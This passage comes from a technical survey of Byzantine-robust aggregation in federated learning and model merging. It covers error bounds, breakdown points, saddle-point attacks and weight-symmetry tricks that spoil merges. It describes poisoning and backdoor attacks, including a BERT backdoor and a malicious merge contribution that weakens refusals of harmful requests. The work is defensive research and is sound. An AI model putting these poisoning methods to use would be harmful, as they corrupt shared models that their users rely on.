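largest-direction standard deviations of the honest vectors. This contains no d, but the constants are large, and the bound gets worse as attackers become rarer. It is 116 standard deviations at ε = 1/12, 188 at 5% and 903 at 1%. With Gaussian data and a very large group, the coordinate-wise median's worst error at 5% is 0.066√d, which stays below 188 until the model has about eight million parameters. The proof that shortening the vectors hardly changes a submission's chance of removal is also loose. For each submission, it allows a failure probability of up to 48% with 262,144 parameters and 12% with the 134 million of the language model BERT.

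The test results are much better than these bounds. The table shows accuracy when a fifth of the contributors are malicious. The two image tasks used 100 contributors, and BERT, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, used 20.

| Task | No attack, plain mean | HiDRA, plain mean | HiDRA, chunked filtering | HiDRA, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
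| Clothing | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

Lee and colleagues report that RandEigen neutralized ten attacks, including several backdoors. One backdoor in BERT worked every time under a plain mean and 6.6% of the time under RandEigen. With no attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The main tests went up to ε = 0.20, well beyond the range of the proof. Results were similar up to 0.33, but above that, either accuracy dropped sharply or backdoors worked as well as they did with no defence. That threshold is close to the limit of one third that Oliveira and colleagues found for related methods.

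None of this shows how RandEigen would fare against an attack designed for it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version of HiDRA they tested is tuned to fixed thresholds, which RandEigen doesn't have. They also warn that limiting the bias is not a complete defence, because an attack might achieve its aim while biasing each update only slightly. Some attackers do this by pushing in the same direction for thousands of rounds.

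### When contributors are few

The yardsticks of 1,000 and 1 in the million-parameter example are for a very large group. They are much closer together in a merge, or in an open training run with 17 contributors.

Suppose h of the n contributors are honest. After subtracting their mean, their h vectors add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others and together they span at most h − 1 directions. The honest vectors have no variance in any other direction. The total variance is therefore a sum of at most h − 1 terms, none greater than the largest-direction variance:

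total variance ≤ (h − 1) · largest-direction variance

Taking square roots shows that the gap between the yardsticks is at most √(h − 1), and therefore at most √(n − 1), regardless of the number of parameters. This second bound is 3 for 10 contributors and 4 for 17.

A weak rule then also has a strong bound. With ten contributors, two of them malicious, the trimmed mean's squared error is at most a third of the total variance, and the total variance is at most seven times the largest-direction variance, so the error is at most 1.53 largest-direction standard deviations. No rule can guarantee an error below 0.58 of these standard deviations, so replacing the trimmed mean with the best possible strong rule would reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of 2.6.

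However, the √d effect remains, because the error is now measured against the honest vectors' standard deviation in their widest direction, which itself grows with √d. Eight honest vectors with a million independent entries are nearly perpendicular to each other after centring, and their large total variance is spread over only seven directions. If each entry has variance 1, random-matrix theory gives a standard deviation of about 1 + √(d/h) in the widest direction, where d is the number of parameters and h is the number of honest vectors.

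| Honest contributors | Total standard deviation | Largest-direction standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 935 | 355 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 995 | 101 | 9.9 |
| 6,500 | 1,000 | 13 | 75 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1.03 | 970 |

With eight honest contributors, a strong rule therefore limits the error to some multiple of 355 instead of the ideal 1. Reaching the ideal would require far more contributors than parameters, and no neural network of useful size has that many contributors.

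The same calculation can be applied to HiDRA's experiments, in which 80 honest contributors trained a network with up to 1.7 million parameters. If their updates had varied independently in every parameter, the largest-direction standard deviation would have been 4.5 within each chunk of 1,000 parameters, which combines to 187 across 1,700 chunks. For whole vectors it would have been 147. Filtering whole vectors with the same relative threshold would therefore have lowered the attack's maximum bias by only about a fifth. Real gradients vary far less evenly, so the true difference may be larger. Still, RandEigen probably succeeded against HiDRA more because the attack was poorly matched to the new rule than because the rule limits what any attacker could do much more tightly.

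Few contributors also can't reveal a population mean, the average that an unlimited number of honest contributors would give. Even without attackers, the mean of n honest vectors typically misses it by

√(total variance / n)

and Oliveira and colleagues show that this term remains in the best achievable error. For ten models with a billion independent parameters of variance 1, the error is √(10⁹/10), or 10,000 standard deviations of a single parameter. Getting it down to one would take a billion models. No aggregation rule can help, since ten vectors contain almost no information about most of the billion directions.

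The number of parameters matters less if honest models differ mainly in a few directions. Oliveira and colleagues measure this by the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the direction where it is largest. If the population's effective rank were 100, the distance between the mean of ten models and the population mean would be only about 3.2 times the standard deviation in that direction, even with a billion parameters. But ten models can't confirm that the rank is this low, because the effective rank calculated from them is at most nine, whatever the population's is.

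Whoever merges the models can avoid the problem by aiming for the mean of the honest models actually submitted, which is also the target in the definition of κ*. In federated learning, the phones in one round represent a much larger population, but their random errors partly cancel over thousands of rounds.

Having few contributors also makes filtering less selective. Suppose nine honest contributors submit task vectors of equal length, a single attacker submits a tenth, and all ten are perpendicular to one another. If the attacker's vector is as long as the others, the variance is equal in all nine directions in which the submissions differ, and nothing distinguishes the attacker. With the usual threshold of √20 times the honest variance, the filter acts only when the malicious vector is more than 2.3 times as long as an honest one. For a lone attacker in a small merge, whole-vector filtering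 therefore does little more than set a loose limit on the vector's length.

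## When honest contributors differ: a lower breakdown point and the case of specialist models

An honest contributor with unusual data sends an unusual vector, and an attacker may do the same. No aggregation rule that works only from the submitted vectors can always tell the two apart, however much computation it uses.

### Two explanations for the same submissions

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, derive the limit from a single set of submissions. Suppose no vector may be longer than Δ, and let u be any vector of length 1. Of n contributors, n − f send −Δu and the other f send Δu. There are two possible explanations:

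- The f contributors who sent Δu are malicious, and the honest mean is −Δu.
- The malicious ones are f of those who sent −Δu. The contributors who sent Δu are then honest, and they pull the honest mean towards Δu by 2fΔ/(n − f).

The combiner receives the same vectors in both cases, so it gives the same answer. No answer can be closer than half the distance between the two honest means to both of them, so in at least one case the error is at least

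fΔ/(n − f)

With two attackers among ten contributors, this is a quarter of the maximum permitted length. The median returns −Δu, which is exactly right in the first case. In the second case, its error is twice the minimum because it ignores every honest contributor in the minority.

This version comes from the same kind of ambiguity as the lower bound on the robustness coefficient κ*, but it measures the error against the maximum permitted length instead of the honest variance.

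### The figure for a trillion parameters

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this bound to argue that very large models can't be both accurate and secure. For a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, they calculate that no rule can guarantee a squared error below 10⁶. They get this figure by squaring f/(n − f), which is about 1/1000, and multiplying the result, 10⁻⁶, by Δ² = 10¹².

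The size of the result comes from the last factor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the radius Δ grows as √d, so a vector can have entries of about 1 in every parameter. They consider this growth typical but do not measure it. A squared error of 10⁶ is a distance of 1,000, while the radius is a million, so the error is a thousandth of the radius, or about 0.001 per parameter. If the radius were fixed at 1, the minimum error would be a distance of 0.001 for any number of parameters. An error of that relative size could still do harm if it pointed in a damaging direction, but the squared error of 10⁶ doesn't show that it would.

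The bound also gives little help in choosing a rule. If the combiner rejects every vector longer than Δ, attackers can move the plain mean by at most 2fΔ/n, which is less than twice the unavoidable minimum. Robust rules do much better than the mean only when honest vectors lie closer together than the length limit alone guarantees.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that secure training is possible if most contributors are honest and each has plenty of data from the same source. They argue that language data is different, because people who disagree about the greatest tennis player will still disagree no matter how much text they supply.

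### Disagreement that grows with the gradient

Many training guarantees, including the ones described earlier, assume that the variance of honest gradients never exceeds a constant G². *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails even in simple regression. For example, with one parameter θ, one honest contributor might have the loss θ²/2 and another a constant loss. Their gradients are then θ and 0, and the variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from zero.

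They therefore use a looser condition, called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity:

(1/|H|) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

Here H is the set of honest contributors, Lᵢ is the loss of contributor i, L_H is the average honest loss, and the sum runs over H. The left side is the total variance of the honest gradients. In the example, the average gradient is θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

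At the best parameters for the honest group, the average gradient is zero, so G² has to cover whatever disagreement remains there. B² covers disagreement that grows as the average gradient does. Roughly speaking, G reflects honest contributors who want different parameters, and B reflects losses that differ in steepness. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* builds a lower bound from two honest losses that show this separation:

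- ((μ + δ)/2)x² + εx
- ((μ − δ)/2)x² − εx

Their average is (μ/2)x². The shift ε contributes to G, and the difference in curvature δ contributes to B. The two constants are not unique, since a larger B often allows a smaller G for the same losses.

### A breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a finite error for all losses that meet this condition unless

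f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The familiar limit of one half therefore applies only when B = 0. It falls to 1/3 at B = 1 and 1/6 at B = 2. Below the breakdown point, there are still losses for which every method ends up above the lowest possible honest loss by at least

(1/8μ) · fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. The table gives this minimum excess loss in units of G²/μ.

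| B | Breakdown point | 1 attacker among 10 | 2 attackers among 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.018 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.031 | No finite bound |
| 3 | 1/11 | No finite bound | No finite bound |

The proof again uses two explanations for the same submissions. A small version with B = 1 needs only three contributors, one of them malicious:

| Contributor | Loss | Gradient |
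|---|---|---|
| 1 | (θ − z)²/2 | θ − z |
| 2 | θ²/(2K) | θ/K |
| 3 | θ²/2 | θ |

If K is large, contributor 2's loss is nearly flat and barely affects the best θ. The best θ is therefore close to z when contributors 1 and 2 are honest. It is 0 when contributors 2 and 3 are honest, and the combiner can't distinguish the two cases.

The condition limits how far apart these two answers can be, but only weakly. If contributors 1 and 2 are honest, the variance of their gradients exceeds the squared average gradient by −θ(θ − z)/K, which is never more than z²/(4K). The condition therefore holds with B = 1 and G = 1 as long as z is at most 2√K. With K = 10,000, z can be 200, and any answer is at least about 100 away from the best θ in one of the two cases. With K = 1,000,000, that distance grows to about 1,000. Since G and B are the same in both examples, they can't limit the error.

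Attackers normally have to match the number of honest contributors to defeat every rule. Here one attacker is enough, because only one of the two honest contributors has a steep loss and the other has almost no effect.

### How close a rule can get to the limit

A rule with robustness coefficient κ allows a squared error of up to κ(G² + B²‖g‖²), where g is the average honest gradient. If κB² is 1 or more, the error can be as large as the gradient, so attackers may cancel it. Allouah and colleagues' guarantee for gradient descent therefore requires κB² < 1.

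For the lowest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), this condition means f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with that coefficient, but the exact calculation for the trimmed mean shows that it is one. Their theorem then guarantees that the trimmed mean works at every malicious fraction below the breakdown point, and that the average squared gradient settles at no more than four times the unavoidable minimum. With two attackers among ten contributors, the trimmed mean requires B² below 3, compared with 1 for the coordinate-wise median, whose coefficient is 1 in that case.

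In these bounds, disagreement also slows training, multiplying its speed by 1 − κB². With two attackers among ten and B² = 2, the trimmed mean may need three times as many steps. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in their experiments, but whether every method must slow down is an open question.

Tracking what each contributor sent is essential against random noise, but it adds little against differences between honest contributors. Gaucher and colleagues find that when contributors send exact gradients, a good aggregation rule without memory already comes within a constant factor of the best possible error.

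The value of B is harder to determine. Allouah and colleagues show that, for convex honest losses, the condition holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest loss. If L is ten times μ, B² is 19 and the theory gives no guarantee once one contributor in 21 is malicious. This is a worst-case value, and actual honest losses may satisfy the condition with a much smaller B.

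For regression, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) calculate the disagreement directly in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*. They find that the equivalent of B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each contributor uses per round. With enough examples, training can tolerate any fraction of malicious contributors below one half, although an error proportional to κ remains if honest contributors have different true parameters.

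This is consistent with the lower breakdown point because Toso and colleagues assume that every contributor's inputs vary equally in all directions. In linear regression, that assumption makes the honest losses equally steep, which rules out the nearly flat loss that the three-contributor example depends on. More data per contributor therefore raises the breakdown point when B comes from sampling noise, but not when honest losses really differ in steepness.

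### What happened in experiments

Allouah and colleagues tested a linear least-squares model with seven honest and three malicious contributors. Each honest contributor had a single data point, different from all the others. The server used the trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing, and the attackers tried four known attacks over 40,000 steps. Training converged, but more slowly than without attackers. A theory that assumes a fixed limit on the variance can't explain the convergence, because least squares generally has no such limit.

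With three attackers among ten contributors, the breakdown point allows a guarantee only if B² is below 4/3, so the result doesn't mean that 30% malicious contributors are always tolerable. In a related test with 20 honest contributors, the theoretical bound followed the shape of the measured error, but once more than a quarter of contributors were malicious, it exceeded the loss at the start of training and was therefore useless.

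In a harder experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest contributors images of only one digit. They added one to nine attackers, who reversed the sign of their gradients, and tried four robust rules, all with nearest-neighbour mixing. Every rule failed to converge once more than a quarter of the contributors were malicious, a breakdown point that corresponds to B² = 2. This result fits the theory but can't show that every other method would have failed at the same point.

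Robust rules can fail even without attackers, as with the rare digits described earlier. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained digit classifiers in two settings. In the first, 20 honest contributors had data with some digits much rarer than others. In the second, the digits were balanced, but five of the 25 contributors were malicious and all copied the same honest one.

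| Rule | No attackers, same source | No attackers, different data | Copying attack, same source | Copying attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

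Larger batches don't solve the problem when contributors have different data, because they bring each gradient closer to its own contributor's average, not to the other contributors' gradients. The copying attack is harmless when everyone has similar data, but when data differ, it causes one honest contributor's gradient to be counted six times. A filter that removed the copies as outliers would also remove the honest original.

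Krum has a further weakness when honest updates form several clusters. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain in *SpectralKrum* that Krum may jump between clusters from round to round or choose a malicious vector in the empty space between them. In their tests on small colour photographs, most contributors had examples from only a few of the ten classes. Krum averaged 26–28% accuracy under attack, less than the coordinate-wise median. The geometric median tends to fall between the clusters at a point that may suit no contributor.

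Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, randomly divides the submissions into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. This reduces the variance between honest groups by a factor of s, but one attacker contaminates a whole group, so the malicious fraction can rise by the same factor. For example, if five of 25 contributors are malicious, groups of two produce 13 averages, of which up to five are contaminated, raising the malicious fraction from 20% to as much as 38%.

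### Five specialists

In model merging, honest contributors can differ to an extreme degree. As an idealized example, suppose five contributors fine-tune the same base model on different tasks, and each task changes a different parameter by 1 and leaves the rest alone. The task vectors are then (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on.

| Rule | Merged task vector | What remains |
|---|---|---|
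| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | No skills |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | No skills |
| Krum | One of the five | One skill at full strength |
| Geometric median | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | Every skill at a fifth of its strength |
| Plain mean | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | Every skill at a fifth of its strength |

For each parameter, four contributors send 0 and one sends 1. The median discards the 1 as an outlier, so the merged model is the base model. All five vectors are equally far apart, so they tie under Krum, which keeps only one. By symmetry, the geometric median equals the mean, so whoever merges the models can restore the skills to full strength with a larger merging coefficient.

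If the fifth contributor is malicious and its change weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests, the numbers stay the same. The geometric median keeps the harmful change at the same strength as each honest skill, and a larger coefficient amplifies them all equally. The coordinate-wise median removes the harmful change, but it also removes the honest skills.

A better robustness coefficient would not help. The honest mean is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0), and the trimmed mean differs from it by 0.5, or 0.58 honest standard deviations. With one attacker among five, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. An error of this size is enough to delete every skill, because the honest mean is itself only 0.58 standard deviations from zero.

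Real task vectors for different tasks tend to be nearly perpendicular, as in the example, but fine-tuning usually changes many parameters slightly instead of one parameter a lot. If all the entries were independent draws from the same bell curve, the median of five task vectors would keep each skill at a fifth of its strength, as the mean does, but would also add noise about two-thirds as long as the mean. The lengths and angles of the task vectors are essentially the same in this case as in the example, up to scale. The median's results differ so much only because the median depends on the choice of axes. Practical merges probably fall between these two cases.

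An honest specialist's task vector can also be much longer than the others. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) merged eight image classifiers, one of which was trained with a learning rate ten times higher than the rest. This made its task vector five to seven times as long. If two perpendicular vectors differ in length by a factor of five, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the longer one and only 0.20 with the shorter one. The merged model therefore changes mostly in the direction of the longer vector. Every merging method tested lost accuracy. With TIES, average accuracy over the eight tasks fell from 74.0% to 59.1%.

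Capping the length of task vectors would limit this damage, but Yoshida and colleagues warn that shrinking a vector without further training can severely reduce its model's own accuracy. They shrank the long vector and then retrained the resulting model to imitate the original on unlabelled data, which brought the TIES average back to 73.1%.

### Small groups

Merges and hospital collaborations often have only a handful of contributors, so a single attacker is a large fraction of the group. With one attacker among n contributors, the condition f/n < 1/(2 + B²) becomes B² < n − 2. A guarantee is impossible with two contributors, and it requires B² to be below 1 with three, below 2 with four and below 3 with five.

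The specialist example lies exactly on this boundary. Suppose, again as an illustration, that task vectors are proportional to gradients at the base model. The total variance of h perpendicular honest vectors of equal length is h − 1 times the squared length of their mean. With one attacker, h is n − 1, so if G is zero, B² must be at least n − 2. The breakdown point is then at most 1/n, which a single attacker reaches. Adding specialists doesn't help if each brings a new, perpendicular task, because the honest mean gets shorter as the malicious fraction falls.

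Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on data from real medical institutions. Four hospitals trained a model to detect heart disease, six regions trained one to predict breast cancer survival, and six centres trained one to classify skin lesions. The study consisted of 54,214 training runs, and each institution took a turn as the attacker.

Several rules do not work in groups this small. With four hospitals, one of them an attacker, there are too few contributors for Bulyan or the original Krum. The trimmed mean is the same as the median, because discarding the highest and lowest of four values leaves the middle two. Bucketing does not help either, because the attacker would contaminate one of only two groups. With six contributors, Krum and the trimmed mean work as intended against one attacker, but not against two.

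Robust rules also reduced the influence of honest institutions with unusual updates. In the heart study, the unusual updates came from the smallest hospital, with 30 patients in its training data. Without weighting by size, the robust rules gave it only 49–66% of an equal share of influence. In the skin study, the largest centre sent the more distant updates, and the median and geometric median reduced its influence to less than half of an equal share. With no attacker present, this lowered the skin model's accuracy, averaged equally across lesion types, from 49.6% under the plain mean to 44.3% under the median. Krum reached only 23.2%, but centred clipping reached 49.4%, so robust rules do not always lower accuracy much.

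Small shifts could still harm individual hospitals. In the heart study, an attacker who stayed one standard deviation from the honest mean lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points with median aggregation and by 0.3 points with the plain mean.

### Unequal weights

Combiners often give more weight to contributors with more data. In the skin study, this raised the accuracy of the plain mean from 49.6% to 54.8%. But with a weighted median, the breakdown point depends on each contributor's share of the weight instead of the number of contributors. A weighted median returns the value at which the running total of the weights reaches one half, so a contributor with more than half the weight determines the result.

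The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the training images, so under the weighted median and weighted geometric median, the shared model was almost entirely that centre's model, even when every centre was honest. When the largest centre attacked, the shared model took on its malicious update under both rules, and accuracy under the weighted median fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. The same would happen in a weighted-median merge that gave one model more than half the total weight.

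Part of the accuracy lost in such an attack comes from the absence of the attacking hospital's honest data. Malkani separated this effect from that of the malicious update by repeating each run without the attacking hospital. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost when the largest skin centre attacked.

| Rule | Lost honest data | Damage from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10.6 | 8.5 |
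| Coordinate-wise median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Centred clipping | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Weighted mean | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Weighted median | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Weighted centred clipping | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted after trimming | 12.1 | 3.0 |

Most of the loss under the unweighted robust rules came from the missing data, which no aggregation rule can replace. In the heart study, when either of the two largest hospitals attacked, the median, geometric median and centred clipping lost 15 to 19 points to the missing data and at most 2.6 to the attack. Without the comparison runs, these defences would have seemed to fail.

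The last row of the table shows a way to keep some of the benefit of weighting. The trimmed mean discards extreme values regardless of weight, then weights those that remain. This limited the damage from the attack to 3.0 points. With no attacker, however, the trimmed mean's accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 54.8% for the weighted mean.

These results come from simple models. The two smaller studies used linear models, and the skin lesion study used a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network. Malkani also assumed that hospitals report their dataset sizes truthfully. A malicious hospital could exaggerate its size to gain influence, and a server that never sees the data could not easily check the claim.

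## What non-convex loss takes away from the guarantees

Linear models like those in the hospital studies normally have a convex loss. Between any two parameter vectors, a convex loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at those two points. Its graph is a single bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest loss. Networks with hidden layers have a non-convex loss, with many valleys separated by ridges, and robust aggregation then guarantees much less. Attackers can hold training at a poor point even though the aggregation rule keeps its error small. The average of several good networks can also be useless, even when every contributor is honest.

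### What a small gradient guarantees

A stationary point is a place where the gradient is zero. If the loss is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum. A convex function also lies above all its tangents, which gives

loss − lowest possible loss ≤ ‖gradient‖ · distance to the best parameters

If the gradient has length 0.01 and the best parameters are 5 away, the loss is at most 0.05 too high.

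With a non-convex loss, a stationary point can also be a poor local minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The gradient's length is zero at all of these points, so telling them apart requires looking at the curvature. At a saddle point, the matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue, which is the curvature in a direction in which the loss decreases.

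The training theorem of Allouah and colleagues guarantees only that the squared gradient falls to about 4κG², and a model exactly at a saddle point meets that bound because its gradient is zero. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that earlier guarantees for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean showed only that the gradient becomes small when the loss is non-convex.

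Two losses with a single parameter w illustrate the difference, the convex (w − 1)² and the non-convex (w² − 1)²/4. Suppose attackers can shift the combined gradient by up to Δ = 0.1 in either direction. With the convex loss, they can stop training only where the true gradient is at most 0.1 in magnitude. At any such point, w is within 0.05 of its best value and the loss is at most 0.0025.

The second loss is zero at its minima, 1 and −1, and has a local maximum of 0.25 at w = 0. Its gradient, w³ − w, is smaller than 0.1 in magnitude between −0.1 and 0.1, so attackers can cancel it there. A model that starts in this range stays at a loss of about 0.25. Reducing Δ to 0.01 makes the range ten times narrower but doesn't lower the loss inside it.

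Attackers can also decide which minimum the model reaches. At w = 0.05 the true gradient is about −0.05, so an honest step moves the model towards 1. The attackers can add 0.1 to the gradient, which makes it about +0.05 and sends the model to −1 instead. Both minima have the same average loss, so no theorem about gradients, curvature or loss would distinguish this outcome from the honest one.

If Δ is larger than 0.385, the steepest slope between the two minima, attackers can hold the model at any point between them, wherever it started.

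### False minima near a saddle point

Without attackers, saddle points are a modest problem because almost any disturbance is enough for gradient descent to move the model away from them. Yin and colleagues use the loss ½w₁² − (λ/2)w₂² near the origin, where λ is the strength of the downward curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w₂ by 1 + ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With ηλ = 0.1, w₂ grows a thousandfold in 73 steps.

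Attackers who can shift the gradient by Δ can prevent escape from the saddle point wherever |w₂| is less than Δ/λ. There, they can also make the combined gradient point back to the origin from every side, so the saddle point looks like a minimum to the server. Yin and colleagues call this a saddle-point attack.

Moving the parameters to a random point nearby helps only if the move is large enough. Suppose the server picks the new point uniformly from a disc of radius r. If r is at most Δ/λ, the model is certain to stay trapped. The probability of staying trapped is still 61% when r is 2Δ/λ, and 13% when r is 10Δ/λ.

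Their remedy, ByzantinePGD, therefore uses large random moves and repeats them:

1. Run gradient descent with a robust aggregation rule until the combined gradient is no longer than 3Δ.
2. Move the parameters to a random point within a set radius, then continue gradient descent for a limited number of steps.
3. If the parameters travel further than a set distance, treat the original point as a saddle and return to step 1 from the new position.
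4. If they don't, go back to the original point and try again. After a set number of failures, accept that point as the result.

The test in step 3 uses distance travelled instead of the loss, so the server doesn't need a second robust rule for reported losses. Each attempt to escape a sufficiently steep saddle succeeds with probability at least one half, so the probability that ten independent attempts all fail is less than one in a thousand.

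At the final parameters, the true gradient is at most 4Δ, because the measured gradient is at most 3Δ and can be off by up to Δ. The curvature in every direction is above roughly −Δ^(2/5), ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm given only gradients with error Δ can guarantee a gradient below Δ/2 or a curvature above −√Δ/2. For Δ = 0.01, this limit on curvature is −0.05, while −Δ^(2/5) is about −0.16. They leave open whether a better method could close this gap.

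The omitted factors matter a great deal for neural networks. The full bound on curvature is

−1900 · (√ρ + L) · Δ^(2/5) · d^(1/5) · log(10/Δ)

where L limits how fast the gradient can change and ρ limits how fast the curvature can. Since L already rules out any curvature below −L, the bound adds nothing unless it is closer to zero than that. The proof shows that it adds nothing when Δ exceeds 1/√d, which is 0.0022 for the digit-reading network with 199,210 parameters.

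Δ would not be that small in practice even without attackers. If each entry of an example's gradient has variance 1, sampling error makes Δ of the order of √(d/(ns)) with n contributors and s examples each. Getting this below 1/√d requires more than d² examples in total, or about 40 billion for the digit network. Yin and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, but better constants would not remove this requirement. For networks of realistic size, their theorem therefore guarantees a small gradient but almost nothing about saddle points.

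*Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2021) speeds up the escape from saddle points by having contributors use second derivatives. The server discards the longest updates and averages the rest. In theory, the gradient then shrinks as T^(−2/3) over T rounds instead of T^(−1/2), so reaching 0.01 takes on the order of 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000. In the experiments, however, ByzantinePGD needed only 25% more iterations than the new method, and these covered two kinds of regression, not neural networks. The paper also cites arguments that the local minima of large networks are about as good as the global one. If so, escaping saddle points is enough for a low average loss, but not for safe behaviour on every input.

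### Two identical networks with a useless average

Non-convexity takes a different form in model merging. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then multiplies the two results by output weights and adds them.

| | Input weights | Output weights | Function |
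|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | relu(x) − relu(−x) = x |
| Network B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −relu(−x) + relu(x) = x |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Network B is network A with its two hidden units swapped. Both return every input unchanged, but averaging their parameters gives a network that always returns zero.

The robustness coefficient and every other measure of bias assume that the mean of the honest contributions is the right answer. If half of the honest contributors submit A and the other half submit B, a rule with no bias returns their average, which is a useless network, and so does the coordinate-wise median. Krum returns either A or B, both of which work perfectly, although by the usual measure its error is one standard deviation of the honest contributions.

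Larger networks have far more equivalent orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a simple network with three layers of 512 units, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Two people who train the same architecture from different random starting points will almost never get the same ordering.

### Linear mode connectivity and alignment

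Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. This is usually measured by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its ends. For networks A and B, the output a quarter of the way along the line is only x/4. If x² averages 1 and the loss is the squared error, the loss rises from 0 at each end to 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

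*Mode Combinability* (2023) credits Frankle and colleagues with first demonstrating linear connections, in 2020, between networks that started from the same parameters. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained by ordinary methods would also be linearly connected once their hidden units were reordered to match.

Git Re-Basin looks for that order. One of its methods reorders the units of one network to bring its parameter vector as close as possible to the other's. Finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so the method improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Each of these smaller problems can be solved exactly and quickly, and the whole search takes seconds to minutes. In the example, swapping B's units back turns B into A, and the barrier disappears.

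Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between two independently trained image classifiers, but *Mode Combinability* points out that their results relied on a particular kind of normalization and on networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual. Later work relaxed the normalization requirement.

Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, trained 1,600 smaller networks on photographs. Using another programmer's version of the code, they could not reproduce a zero barrier. Merging many networks at once also worked badly, with accuracy falling sharply between four and eight networks. The many-model version of Git Re-Basin aligns each network with the mean of the others, and that mean may be useless before alignment. Merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, worked much better.

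Alignment offers little protection against malicious contributors because they don't have to train their networks normally. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect. A contributor could therefore submit a network that passes every test on its own but spoils the merge.

### Why a shared base model helps

Fine-tuning avoids most of this trouble. Contributors start from the same base model and change it only slightly, so each hidden unit usually keeps its position and roughly its role. McMahan and colleagues likewise found that averaging digit classifiers worked well only when the classifiers had started from the same initial weights.

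*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a bound for two networks θ₁ and θ₂:

loss of the average − average loss ≤ (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Halving the distance between them cuts the possible damage to a quarter. The bound follows from the fact that adding (L/2)‖θ‖² to the loss makes it convex. The same argument works for any number of models and gives

loss of the average − average loss ≤ (L/2) · total variance

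The total variance that limits a robust rule's error therefore also limits how much averaging can hurt when everyone is honest. Both limits are tighter when the honest models lie close together.

The bound is less useful when the models being merged are specialists. It compares the merged model's loss with the specialists' average loss on the same data. If that data covers all their tasks, each specialist does badly on most of it, so their average loss is high and a merged model could meet the bound while losing much of every skill.

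### Models altered to spoil a merge

Since 2025, researchers have used these symmetries to help model owners stop other people from merging their models. The owner publishes a model that works normally on its own but ruins any merge that includes it.

*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) introduced PaRaMS, which reorders hidden units and rescales attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. An attention head uses some of its weights only through their products. Weights of 6 and 2 have the same product as 60 and 0.2, so replacing one pair with the other doesn't change the head's output. But averaging the two pairs gives 33 and 1.1, whose product is 36.3 instead of 12.

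MergeLock, from *Model Unmerging* (2025), applies more general transformations of the same kind. The loss then rises sharply along almost the entire line between a protected model and an unprotected one.

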